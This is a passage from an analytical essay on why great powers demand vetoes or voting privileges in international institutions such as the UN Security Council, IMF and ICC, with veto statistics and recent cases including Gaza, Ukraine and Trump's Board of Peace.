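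The UN Charter avoided this problem by leaving sanctions and the use of force to Security Council decisions, which the United States could veto. A veto protects a state from duties that an institution creates by voting, but much less from duties that the treaty itself imposes.

### The Soviet Union and the IMF

At Bretton Woods the Soviet Union obtained 12.3 percent of the votes in the Fund. The negotiators also let a member change its exchange rate without the Fund's approval if the change did not affect other members' transactions, which suited the Soviet government because it controlled all its foreign trade. The Soviet delegates signed the conference's final act, but Moscow did not join by the deadline at the end of 1945.

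Historians have offered several reasons why the Soviet Union did not join the International Monetary Fund. Members had to report their gold reserves and trade figures, which the Soviet government kept secret. They also had to pay part of their quota in gold, up to $300 million in the Soviet case. The Soviet government had asked for a large American loan and had not received it. And the Fund was meant mainly to make payments between market economies easier, which was of little use to a planned economy.

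The Soviet Union's votes would also have given it less power than they appeared to. Most amendments to the Fund's treaty then needed four-fifths of the votes, so the United States, with 27.9 percent, could block one alone. To block an amendment, the Soviet Union would have needed allies with nearly another 8 percent, and even China's votes would not have been enough. In ordinary decisions, it would have had a large share of the votes but still been in the minority among capitalist states.

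The veto let the Soviet Union block nearly anything at the UN, but Dolff thinks that Stalin valued the organisation's purpose as well as this protection. The war had killed about 25 million Soviet citizens, and an alliance of the victors might prevent another invasion. A leading position would also show that other powers had accepted the Soviet Union as an equal. Dolff is arguing against an older view, in which the veto also mattered but Stalin joined mainly to avoid being left out and to stop the organisation from turning against him.

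Russia joined the IMF in 1992 with about 3 percent of the votes, a quarter of the share Stalin had declined. By then its economy was collapsing and it needed loans.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government considered handing them over in stages to an international authority. A State Department report of March 1946, written by consultants who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that this authority own the world's supply of fissionable raw materials and run every dangerous plant. It would spread its plants among several countries so that each would have some of them if the scheme collapsed. The consultants hoped this would make states less afraid to join.

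Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, turned the report into a tougher proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list his main changes. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters, to survey Soviet resources as the first step, and to impose "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" on violators, possibly including atomic attack.

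Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Council's veto would apply to every atomic question. The American government found early disarmament unacceptable. It was demobilising its army while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, writes that the United States refused to give up the bomb without adequate controls. American officials disagreed among themselves about the veto, but they did not consider concessions on their own plan as a whole.

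At the end of December, ten members of the Commission voted for Baruch's proposal, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe call the Soviet abstention an effective veto, since international control could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union said it abstained because the proposal did not prohibit the bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably "strategically worthless" to both sides. If inspectors had caught the Soviet Union building a secret bomb, it could have used a veto to stop the Council from ordering punishment, but the United States could still have threatened war. Without a veto, the Council could have ordered punishment, but somebody would still have had to fight the Soviet Union to carry it out. A resolution might have brought allies and legal cover, but Baruch was giving up a good deal of negotiating room for it.

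The order of the steps mattered more, because the Soviet Union would have revealed where its mines and factories were before the United States gave up anything comparable. If the Americans had then lost interest, they would have kept both their bombs and this information. Zaidi and Dafoe call this ability to abandon the process partway through with little loss a "hidden U.S. veto". Baruch, who had attacked the formal Soviet veto, was thus keeping an informal one for the United States.

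The Baruch Plan is not a clean example of a great power refusing to join without a veto, because the Soviet Union had several other good reasons to refuse. It was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949. Washington and Moscow also both wanted to use the talks for propaganda. Nobody offered Moscow the rest of the American plan with the veto restored, so we can't tell whether that would have changed its answer.

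### Two treaties without the United States

The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. About 120 states belong to it. None has a veto over the court's decisions, and the United States, China and Russia are not members.

The American government had wanted the Security Council to control which cases the court could take, so that any permanent member could keep a case out. The negotiators instead let the Council suspend an investigation for a year at a time, but only by passing a resolution. If the court investigated American soldiers, the United States would need nine votes for a suspension, and Russia could veto it. The Council can also send the court cases from countries that have not joined, and there the five permanent members kept their usual power to veto.

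Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, warned before the Rome conference that a treaty without a clear American veto would be "dead on arrival" in the Senate. His warning supports the claim that strong states stay out without privileges. But Helms opposed the whole idea of the court, so a veto might not have won him over.

The United Kingdom and France joined the International Criminal Court, although both often send troops abroad. France had obtained a clause allowing any new member to exclude war crimes by its nationals or on its territory from the court's jurisdiction for seven years. It used the clause when it ratified in 2000 and gave up the exemption in 2008. The temporary exemption was apparently enough for France, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, to join without a veto. Staying out also protects a state less than it might expect, because the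 court can try its nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory.

The second treaty gave the United States far more. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea created an authority to license mining on the deep ocean floor. President Ronald Reagan refused to sign, partly because he thought developing countries would control the new body. In 1994 negotiators rewrote the mining rules to meet American and other industrial countries' objections. They dropped compulsory transfers of technology and limits on production, and they changed how the authority would decide:

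- The country with the largest economy on the day the convention came into force gets a seat on the authority's 36-member Council. That was the United States, and since the date is fixed, no later change in the world economy can give the seat to China.
- A majority within any of several groups on the Council can block a decision. The United States would belong to a group of four large consumers of minerals, so it would need two allies.
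- A finance committee has to agree on budgets by consensus. The five largest contributors have guaranteed places on it until the authority can pay for itself.

The United States has not joined, despite its guaranteed seat. President Bill Clinton signed the agreement in July 1994, but the Senate has never voted on it. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the convention in 2004 and 2007, but in 2012, 34 senators said they opposed it, just enough to prevent a two-thirds majority. The revised rules satisfied almost every other major industrial country, and Germany, France, Japan, China, Russia and the United Kingdom had all joined by the end of 1997.

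The United States gives up little by staying out of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It treats most of the convention's navigation rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed, and its navy can defend its own passage. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for deep-sea mining under a 1980 American law, without the approval of the International Seabed Authority. Senators who dislike paying royalties to an international body see no reason to do so for a seat on the authority's council that the United States doesn't need.

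| Institution | What strong states were offered | Joined | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | Veto for every Council member | UK, France, Italy, Japan; later Germany and the Soviet Union | United States |
| IMF | Votes by quota | United States, UK, China, France | Soviet Union, until Russia joined in 1992 |
| UN | Veto for five states | All five | None |
| Baruch Plan | No veto in atomic matters | Never took effect | Soviet Union refused |
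| Seabed authority | Guaranteed American seat, blocking by groups | UK, France, China, Russia | United States |
| International Criminal Court | No veto over the court | UK, France | United States, China, Russia |

The League of Nations, the IMF and the International Seabed Authority each offered a privilege to a great power that declined it, so privileges alone are not enough. The evidence that they are necessary is more mixed, because the United Kingdom and France joined the International Criminal Court without them.

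### Was the UN veto indispensable?

Richard Goldstone, a South African judge who was the first chief prosecutor of the UN tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, writes in a passage quoted by James that China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States would undoubtedly have refused to join the UN without permanent membership and the veto. James thinks that only the Soviet, British and American vetoes were indispensable, and that the scope of the veto was also open to negotiation.

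van der Merwe and Hadshar, in *Research note on the UN Charter*, published by Forethought, take a position between the two. They think that some kind of veto was close to inevitable but that France's seat was highly contingent. They are also less sure about the veto's broad scope, which might have been narrower if the Cold War had not set in. They warn that the note rests on about 20 hours of work and that no specialist has reviewed it.

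The argument that the veto was inevitable rests on several pressures. Congress wanted a veto for the United States, and the Soviet Union would then have demanded one too. The great powers could keep amendments they disliked out of the draft. Governments also expected the UN to have serious military forces of its own, which made control over their use more important. If any one of these pressures had been absent, the others might still have produced a veto. This argument is more convincing than one that relies on a single threat from Stalin or a senator, since negotiators exaggerate.

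Some of the supporting history is wrong, however. The note says Congress rejected the League because it lacked a veto, but every member of the League's Council had one. It also says the United States and the Soviet Union both used the veto on matters other than war and peace within a couple of years, but the United States did not cast its first veto until 1970. These mistakes don't undermine the case for a veto over the use of force, but they weaken the note's account of how the veto came to be used so broadly.

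Goldstone's claim holds up best for the United States and the Soviet Union. Stalin rejected several weaker versions of the veto, and American leaders expected the Senate to do the same. Some doubt remains even here, because the Senate's 89 to 2 vote was for a Charter that included the veto, and it doesn't show how many senators would have opposed one with a narrower veto.

The claim looks weak for China. Dolff writes that China consented easily because, after being weak for so long, it was eager to be accepted as a leader. He says the British also agreed without serious difficulty, partly because Churchill could see that the empire's power was declining. A British government would hardly have welcomed a Council on which only Washington and Moscow had vetoes, but it might still have joined. James's figure of three may therefore be too high if it means the number of states that would have stayed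 away without a veto. Goldstone does not include France in his list.

James is most persuasive about the scope of the veto. The United States and the Soviet Union needed protection against being forced into a war or having the UN's forces turned on them, but it doesn't follow that they needed a veto over peaceful settlement, new members or the choice of Secretary-General. A privilege could also be too broad for another great power to accept. In June 1945 the Americans said that they could not sign a Charter that let one state veto discussion, and Stalin gave way. Both sides had to find the terms acceptable before they would join, and several different vetoes could have met that condition.

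### Leaving and staying

A veto did not keep great powers in the League. Japan blocked a Council resolution on its invasion of Manchuria in 1931. Two years later the Assembly condemned Japan under a procedure that did not count the votes of the parties to a dispute, and Japan left. Germany and Italy, which also had permanent seats on the Council, left in 1933 and 1937. All three had decided to take territory by force, and no voting rule could make membership useful for that.

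The Soviet Union stayed in the UN despite losing an early Security Council vote that it could not veto. In January 1946, before the Council had discussed its rules of procedure, Iran complained that the Soviet Union was interfering in its affairs. Soviet troops were occupying northern Iran and protecting separatist governments there. Iran renewed the complaint in March, after the deadline for the troops' withdrawal had passed. Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, tried to keep the complaint off the agenda, but the veto did not apply to agenda decisions, and he walked out when he lost. Dolff thinks the affair helped to destroy Moscow's belief that the UN could be a tool for great-power cooperation.

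The Soviet Union boycotted the Security Council in 1950 over China's seat, but it returned in August, after the Council had passed resolutions on Korea without it, and resumed using the veto. This is some of the clearest evidence that a veto helps keep its holder in. A member that stays away loses the power to block decisions that may still affect it. The veto also protects a permanent member from expulsion. The League could expel a member without counting its vote, as it did the Soviet Union. The UN General Assembly can expel a state only if the Security Council recommends it, and a permanent member can veto the recommendation.

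But states without a veto have also stayed in the UN. Indonesia is the only member that has announced its withdrawal, in 1965, and it returned the following year. If nearly 190 countries stay in without a veto, the veto can't be the main reason the other five stay.

The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 are a better comparison, because one government reviewed many organisations at about the same time. Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2025 and announced in July that it would also leave UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from another 66 organisations and treaties.

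| Body | American power over decisions | American choice, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Veto | Stayed |
| IMF and World Bank | About 16 percent of votes; can block amendments | Stayed |
| International Telecommunication Union | One equal vote | Stayed |
| WHO | One equal vote | Left in January 2026 |
| UNESCO | One equal vote | Leaves at the end of 2026 |
| UN climate convention | Consensus, so a veto in practice | Withdrawal ordered in January 2026 |

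The United States has stayed in the bodies where it has special voting power and left two where it had an equal vote. But it has also stayed in the telecommunication union, where it has an equal vote and which coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits that American companies need. It is leaving the climate convention, even though it could have held up almost any decision there. Trump objected to the purpose of that treaty, much as senators had objected to Article X.

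US policy has also changed while the voting rules stayed the same. Trump began to leave the WHO in 2020, Joe Biden stopped the withdrawal on his first day in office in 2021, and Trump resumed it on his first day back. The United States has decided to leave UNESCO three times and returned twice. Voting rules may help explain which organisations a hostile president chooses to leave, but they can't explain the timing.

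The dispute over Palestinian membership shows more directly what a veto does. In 2011 UNESCO's members admitted Palestine over American opposition. American law then required the government to stop paying its dues, and the Trump administration cited Palestine's membership when it announced the latest withdrawal. In April 2024 twelve members of the Security Council voted to recommend Palestine for full UN membership, but the United States vetoed the resolution and so avoided being outvoted as it had been at UNESCO. The UNESCO defeat gave later opponents of the organization a reason to leave, though it did not make exit inevitable, since the United States rejoined under Biden in 2023 with Palestine still a member.

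The IMF and World Bank provide a similar comparison. In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that both spent too much time on climate and social issues. His government made the same complaint about bodies it was leaving, but he said that the United States would stay in these two and use its leadership to change their priorities, which a large shareholder can reasonably expect to do. The institutions are also useful to Washington in other ways. In the same month, for example, the IMF agreed to lend $20 billion to Argentina, whose president is an ally of Trump. So the votes probably helped keep the United States in, but it might have stayed even with a smaller share.

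A state can remain a member without paying what it owes. At the start of 2026 the United States owed more than $2 billion to the UN's regular budget. A state that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but the Charter has no such penalty for the Security Council. A permanent member can therefore keep its veto while withholding money the rest of the organisation needs.

### The Board of Peace

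The Board of Peace, which Trump founded in January 2026, shows how states respond when one government asks for much more than a veto. A Security Council resolution had approved the Board in November 2025 to oversee the rebuilding of Gaza. Moitra (2026) points out in *The Charter of the Board of Peace* that the resolution described a transitional body for Gaza, while the Board's own charter suggests a much wider role. The charter that accompanied the invitations, which Magid published in *Full text*, does not mention Gaza.

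Each member state has one vote and decisions require a majority, but they also need the chairman's approval. The charter names Trump personally as chairman, separately from his role as the American representative, so he could keep the post after leaving the presidency. He chooses his own successor, and can otherwise be replaced only if an Executive Board, whose members he selects and can dismiss, unanimously finds him incapacitated.

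Unlike a permanent member of the Security Council, the chairman can also issue resolutions himself. He decides which states to invite and whether to renew their three-year terms, approves the agenda, and has the final say on what the charter means. Amendments need his consent. He can expel a member unless two-thirds of the members object, which would take 19 of 28 members. A state that pays more than $1 billion in the first year is exempt from the three-year limit, but he can still remove it.

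The members' obligations are light by comparison. They can leave at once by writing a letter, their contributions are voluntary, and the Board needs their consent to include them in a mission or to act on their territory. These terms help explain why anyone accepted such a powerful chairman. Under Daßler and colleagues' model, weak states should be willing to join a body they can't control if they can leave it freely, as the Board's members can.

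Axios' *Macron declines to join Trump's Gaza peace board* (2026) reported that Trump had invited 58 leaders. The Board of Peace website lists 28 members, including the United States, Egypt, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Israel. Several are Gaza's neighbours or had helped negotiate the ceasefire, and many others had reasons to want Trump's goodwill. The United States is the only permanent member of the Security Council on the list. According to Associated Press' *Who's on Trump's Board of Peace and who has said no* (2026), the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Sweden and Ukraine were among those that said they would not join, at least for now. China, Russia and India had not committed. Trump withdrew Canada's invitation.

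Countries objected to more than the chairman's powers. Italy's objection came closest to the issue of equal treatment. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an Italian newspaper report that Italy's constitution would not allow it to join a group led by another country's leader. Slovenia thought the Board's mandate was too broad and could undermine an order based on the UN Charter. Similarly, France's foreign minister, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), supported Trump's peace plan but not an organisation that would replace the UN. Norway also wanted to know how the Board would relate to the UN, according to Daily Sabah's *Germany, Norway, Sweden decline Trump’s ‘Board of Peace’*.

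European governments were also quarrelling with Trump over Greenland and tariffs when the invitations arrived, so their refusals can't show exactly how much privilege they would accept. For France and the United Kingdom, joining would have meant submitting to another leader's veto in a body that might compete with the UN Security Council, where they have their own. The states that stayed out included most of the rich democracies that could have paid for reconstruction, although the Gulf monarchies that joined could afford a good deal of it. Nearly a year after the ceasefire, Magid's *Board of Peace reps meet Trump at White House* described the Gaza plan as largely stalled. Hamas had still not disarmed, and the international force meant to secure the territory was not fully in place. A larger membership might have eased these problems but could not have solved them by itself.

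## What did the veto cost in results and in legitimacy?

The UN kept its five permanent members, but each could stop the Security Council from acting on the wars that member cared about most. By 7 April 2026 they had cast 320 vetoes, according to SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), a tally that accompanies a handbook on Council procedure. That total includes vetoes that blocked a phrase in an amendment and vetoes that closed a route for food and medicine, but not the drafts that sponsors abandoned because they expected a veto.

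### Who cast the vetoes

| | 1946–65 | 1966–89 | 1990–April 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 101 | 13 | 42 | 156 |
| United States | 0 | 67 | 27 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 27 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 1 | 2 | 19 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 14 | 0 | 18 |
| All five | 109 | 123 | 88 | 320 |

A permanent member needs its veto only when it would otherwise lose the vote. In the early years the United States had enough support on the Council to defeat Soviet proposals in an ordinary vote, so it did not need its veto, while the Soviet Union used its own often. Since 1970 the United States has cast more vetoes than any other permanent member, most often to protect Israel. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) links this reversal to decolonisation, which brought in many members that disagreed with the West. The United States also joined France and the United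 Kingdom in vetoing ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981.

France and the United Kingdom last used the veto in December 1989, when they helped the United States block a condemnation of its invasion of Panama. China cast only five vetoes before 2007 but has used the veto more often since then, always together with Russia.

About a third of the Soviet and Russian vetoes blocked applications for UN membership and did not concern a war. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, explain that the Soviet government was retaliating against what it saw as a Western effort to keep out the socialist states of eastern Europe. Some countries applied repeatedly, and Moscow vetoed them each time.

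Published veto totals vary because people count different things. When China and Russia both vote against a draft, they cast two vetoes but block one resolution. The UN's own list, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* table, omits three amendments that the United States and Russia vetoed in 2023 and 2025. A permanent member's vote against a draft is a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed, as the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) points out. Newspapers often call other votes against a draft vetoes too. Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* (2026) describes a draft that had four votes in favour and would have failed whatever the United States did.

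In October 2026 India's envoy to the UN said that there had been 331 vetoes on about 200 resolutions. SCProcedure's tally, plus two vetoes that China and Russia cast in September, comes to 322 vetoes on 266 proposals. Excluding 60 membership applications and two votes on the Secretary-General leaves 204 proposals, which drew only 262 vetoes. The envoy therefore seems to have combined the total for all vetoes with the number of proposals on peace and security alone. The envoy's total is also nine too high, unless the permanent members cast other vetoes between April and October.

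### The hidden veto

A permanent member often gets its way before any vote. Under threat of a veto, sponsors may withdraw a draft or cut the parts the member dislikes. *Can the UN Security Council Still Help Keep the Peace?* (Hathaway and Patrick, 2024) reports on a workshop of diplomats and scholars who thought the threat also led elected members to censor themselves.

For example, in the spring of 2026 Iran, at war with the United States and Israel, was blocking the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. Bahrain drafted a resolution for the Gulf states, which wanted permission to use force to protect shipping. According to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (2026), the sponsors weakened the text several times in the hope that Russia and China would abstain. Agence France-Presse's *Russia, China veto UN resolution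 on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026) confirms that they removed the permission to use force. The version put to a vote on 7 April strongly encouraged interested states to coordinate defensive efforts. Eleven members voted for it, Colombia and Pakistan abstained, and Russia and China still vetoed it.

The Gulf states had lost what they most wanted before the meeting began, though the official record shows only one blocked draft. According to The Pioneer's *Russia, China veto UN plan on Strait of Hormuz*, it is doubtful that the final text would have affected the war even if the Council had adopted it. It is also unclear whether the original text would have done more good than harm, since it could have brought more countries into the fighting.

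The number of vetoes can also overstate what the Council lost. A government sometimes forces a vote so that a rival has to cast an embarrassing veto. Sievers and Daws think that some members have become less willing to hide the Council's divisions since 2000, and especially since 2010. Security Council Report counts 37 vetoed drafts between 2015 and 2024, compared with 30 in the previous 25 years. Some of that increase may be drafts that sponsors would once have quietly withdrawn.

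Members can also obstruct the Council's committees, because these work by consensus. In 2026 China and Russia rejected eight experts whom UN officials had proposed for a panel to monitor sanctions on Iran, according to diplomats quoted in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The committee in charge of those sanctions still had no chair in September, so it could not work. Very little monitoring was therefore taking place when the two countries vetoed the panel's renewal on 17 September.

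### When a mandate runs out

A veto normally preserves the existing situation, but it can also end a mission or panel that is up for renewal, and the Council sets up many of these for a year or less. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea for 14 years. Thirteen members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained.

The UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ended in the same way in October 2026. Morocco controls most of the territory, and the mission had been there since 1991 to monitor a ceasefire and prepare a referendum on its future. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, describes two drafts. The American draft would have closed the mission at the end of April 2027 and backed Moroccan sovereignty. It had 11 votes, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft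 Backed by 11* (2026), but Russia vetoed it. Russia's draft would have extended the mission for a year, but only three members voted for it, with one against and eleven abstaining. The mandate expired the next day, at least six months earlier than under either proposal.

A permanent member can have as much influence over how long a Council measure lasts as over whether it begins. If the measure has no end date, a permanent member can keep it in force by vetoing any resolution to end it, which the lawyer David Caron called a "reverse veto". The United States and the United Kingdom could therefore maintain the open-ended sanctions that the Council imposed on Iraq in 1990 long after many other members wanted them lifted.

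### Syria

Hathaway and Patrick describe a lasting pattern in which the Council fails when a permanent member is fighting a war or supporting one side in it. Syria, Ukraine and Gaza fit this pattern. Of the 58 draft resolutions that permanent members vetoed between 2000 and September 2025, 42 concerned these wars or other matters involving Israel and the Palestinians. The votes below are given in the order yes, no and abstain, and come from SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025).

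| Date | What the draft would have done | Vetoed by | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2014 | Sent the war in Syria to the International Criminal Court | Russia, China | 13–2–0 |
| 11 July 2023 | Extended cross-border aid to Syria for nine months | Russia | 13–1–1 |
| 25 February 2022 | Deplored the invasion of Ukraine and demanded withdrawal | Russia | 11–1–3 |
| 30 September 2022 | Rejected Russia's annexation of Ukrainian regions | Russia | 10–1–4 |
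| 8 December 2023 | Demanded a humanitarian ceasefire in Gaza | United States | 13–1–1 |
| 22 March 2024 | Backed a Gaza ceasefire linked to talks on hostages | Russia, China | 11–3–1 |
| 4 June 2025 | Demanded a permanent ceasefire in Gaza | United States | 14–1–0 |

Russia vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria between 2011 and 2023, and China joined it on ten of them. The first, in October 2011, would have condemned the Syrian government's attacks on protesters and raised the possibility of sanctions. Nine members voted for it and four abstained. Russia and China said that they did not want another Libya. The Council had imposed sanctions on the Libyan government in February 2011 and authorised force to protect civilians less than three weeks later, with Russia and China abstaining from the second vote. NATO's air campaign then helped rebels to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. The objection had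 a basis in these events, but it also suited Russia, which sold weapons to Syria and had a naval base there.

None of the 18 drafts would have authorised force. Several condemned attacks, threatened or imposed sanctions, or tried to keep chemical weapons inspectors at work. It is hard to show that these measures would have shortened the war while Russia and Iran were supporting the government. The proposed referral to the International Criminal Court had a discouraging precedent. The Council referred the war in Darfur to the court in 2005, but Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, stayed in office for another 14 years without facing trial there.

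The Council could still act when Russia agreed. In 2013, after threatening air strikes, the United States negotiated a plan with Russia to remove Syria's declared chemical weapons, and the Council made it binding. In 2014 the Council let UN convoys enter Syria through four border crossings without the Syrian government's permission.

The damage is clearest in the case of those convoys, because they had already run for years and the Council had shown it could make them work. Russia and China vetoed renewals in December 2019 and July 2020, and the other members accepted two crossings and then one. In July 2023 Russia vetoed a nine-month extension for the last crossing. Deliveries later resumed there, but with the permission of the government that the arrangement had been designed to bypass.

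### Ukraine

In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that called the referendum it had organised in Crimea invalid. Thirteen members voted for the draft and China abstained. In 2015 Russia vetoed an international tribunal for the people who had shot down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine. Russia held the Council's rotating presidency when it launched its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and its ambassador chaired the meeting at which he vetoed the demand for Russian troops to leave.

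Without a Russian veto, the Council would have made that demand. Russia would almost certainly have ignored it, and no government was offering to send an army against Russia under a UN flag to enforce it. The Council might also have ordered every UN member to impose sanctions. That could have mattered much more, because Western governments' own sanctions did not bind countries such as India and China, which bought large amounts of Russian oil. But both had abstained even on the text deploring the invasion. A draft requiring them to stop buying the oil would have needed nine votes, and it would have struggled to keep all 11 of that text's supporters.

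The other members had one way around the veto. Two days later they used a procedural vote, which Russia could not block, to call an emergency session of the General Assembly. There, 141 states demanded that Russia withdraw, though the demand was not binding.

In February 2025 Russia used its veto to protect an American text. The United States, now under Trump, had proposed a short resolution calling for a swift end to the war in Ukraine without saying who had started it. European members tried to add language supporting Ukraine, and Russia vetoed two of their amendments, which had nine and eleven votes in favour. The United States abstained on both. The Council then adopted the American text with ten votes. France and the United Kingdom abstained, though either could have vetoed it.

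### Gaza

The United States vetoed six draft resolutions and one amendment on the war in Gaza between October 2023 and September 2025. At first a few Security Council members abstained. By November 2024 the United States was voting alone against the other 14 members (UN Geneva, *United States vetoes Gaza ceasefire resolution at Security Council*, 2024). All ten elected members sponsored the June 2025 draft (UN Geneva, *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding permanent ceasefire in Gaza*, 2025).

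Africanews' *US vetoes UN Security Council resolution demanding Gaza ceasefire* (2025) gives the American reasons for that veto. The draft did not make the ceasefire depend on the release of hostages, condemn Hamas for the attack of 7 October 2023 or require it to disarm. Russia and China vetoed two American drafts that also had majority support, one in October 2023 and the other in March 2024. An Arab member of the Council also voted against each draft, the United Arab Emirates in 2023 and Algeria in 2024.

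When the United States abstained in March 2024, the Council demanded an immediate ceasefire for the month of Ramadan. In June the Council endorsed an American plan to end the war. Neither resolution stopped the fighting. Hathaway and Patrick note that neither had any enforcement provisions and that Israel continued fighting without a pause.

An arms embargo or sanctions might have had more effect, especially if the United States, which supplied many of Israel's weapons, had observed them. But a Council that could outvote the United States would still have needed American cooperation. The ceasefire of October 2025 came from negotiations that the United States led, with Egypt, Qatar and Turkey, and the Council endorsed the plan a month later. The vetoes mainly relieved Israel and the United States of diplomatic pressure, and it is unknown whether that pressure would have led to an earlier ceasefire.

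### Choosing the Secretary-General

The veto also applies when the Council recommends a Secretary-General for the General Assembly to appoint. SCProcedure lists two such vetoes. In March 1953 the Soviet Union blocked Lester Pearson of Canada, and in November 1996 the United States blocked a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali of Egypt, although the other 14 members supported him.

Most vetoes of candidates for UN Secretary-General leave no official record, because the Security Council meets in private and tests opinion with informal ballots. In 1981 China voted against a third term for Kurt Waldheim 16 times, while the United States kept blocking his rival, Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. Both men eventually stood aside for Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru. The Council later gave permanent members ballots of a different colour, so that candidates could see whether a "discourage" vote came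 from a state with a veto. António Guterres won in 2016 after a ballot in which 13 members encouraged him and none discouraged him.

The permanent members' veto over the choice of Secretary-General favours candidates who have annoyed none of the five, even though a Secretary-General may have to criticise them. But the UN once kept a Secretary-General in office without a permanent member's agreement, and it went badly. After the Soviet Union vetoed a new term for Trygve Lie in 1950, the General Assembly extended his existing term. The Soviet government then refused to deal with him, so he could hardly mediate between the great powers, and he announced his resignation in 1952.

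The same rule applies to choosing a successor to Guterres, whose second term ends on 31 December 2026. Argentina nominated Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors report on Iran's nuclear programme. To be chosen, he needed the consent of the United States, which had bombed Iran, and of Russia and China, which were vetoing the panel on Iranian sanctions.

### Does the veto weaken belief in the Council?

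The Council depends on governments to carry out its decisions. In *After Anarchy* (2007), the political scientist Ian Hurd writes that a state might obey a rule because it fears punishment, expects to gain, or believes the rule is rightful. He argues that much of the Council's power comes from this belief. It makes states want the Council's approval, but it also lets weaker states resist a decision by persuading others that it is not legitimate.

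His main example is the sanctions on Libya, which the Council imposed in 1992 to make Gaddafi's government surrender two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The United States and the United Kingdom could veto any attempt to lift the sanctions, but they could not make other governments enforce them. Libya argued that the two countries were denying it a fair hearing, and offered to let the suspects stand trial in a neutral country. In June 1998 African governments declared that they would stop observing some of the sanctions. Within three months the United States and the United Kingdom accepted a trial in the Netherlands, which they had long rejected.

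Erik Voeten offers a different explanation in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (2005). Like Thompson, he thinks governments and citizens look to the Council far more for reassurance than for impartial judgement. If Russia and China agree not to block an American intervention, other countries can expect it to stay within limits that rivals will tolerate. On this view, the veto helps make the Council's approval valuable. Voeten's account explains why governments keep seeking approval from a body that so few of them consider fair, though Hurd's better explains why they want to be seen as obeying fair rules.

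Many officials say the veto has damaged the Council. Guterres said in a 2024 speech that the Council's failure to act had "severely — perhaps fatally — undermined its authority" (quoted in Chesterman, *Untied Nations?*, 2025). Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called repeated vetoes a "poster child" for global gridlock (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). In October 2026 a Pakistani diplomat said that misuse of the veto undermined the credibility of the whole UN, and called for the veto to be abolished or severely restricted (Geo News, 2026).

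Many of these complaints are about particular outcomes. In September 2026 the United States accused Russia and China of shielding Iran from independent scrutiny, a year after its own latest veto on Gaza. The United Kingdom criticised the same vetoes but has kept its own veto power. Pakistan's position is more consistent, though its rival, India, wants a permanent seat.

Public opinion is also hard to interpret. A 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 35 countries found that a median of 58 percent viewed the UN favourably and 31 percent unfavourably. In Israel only 21 percent viewed it favourably, even though the American veto had repeatedly protected the Israeli government, so Israelis evidently judged the UN by other things. Because the survey asked about the UN as a whole, respondents may have been thinking of refugee camps or vaccines as much as the Council.

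Experiments can separate the effects of rules and results more cleanly. In a survey experiment in four countries, reported in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg gave respondents different information about how international organisations made decisions and how well they performed. Both kinds of information affected how legitimate people considered the organisations. The experiment tested general qualities, such as fairness and expertise, and fewer of them mattered for security bodies than for economic ones. It did not test the veto itself, so it can't show how much the veto reduces legitimacy.

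*The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect* (Chapman and Reiter, 2004) examined American presidents' approval ratings in international disputes from 1945 to 2001, and found that the Council's support raised a president's rating by up to nine points. Some of this increase may reflect the kinds of disputes in which the Council gives its support. Even so, the finding suggests that Americans still gave the Council's approval some weight after decades of vetoes.

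A direct test would vary the voting rule and the result separately. Some respondents would read that the Council had passed a ceasefire resolution, and others that it had failed to. Within each group, half would read that five states had a veto and half that all members had equal votes. If people were unhappy only when the resolution failed, the problem would be deadlock. If they also objected to a resolution that passed under the unequal rule, the privilege itself would be reducing support for the Council.

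### The case for the veto

Defenders of the veto say it prevents the UN from ordering force against a nuclear power, keeps rivals talking in one place, and does not affect most of the Council's work.

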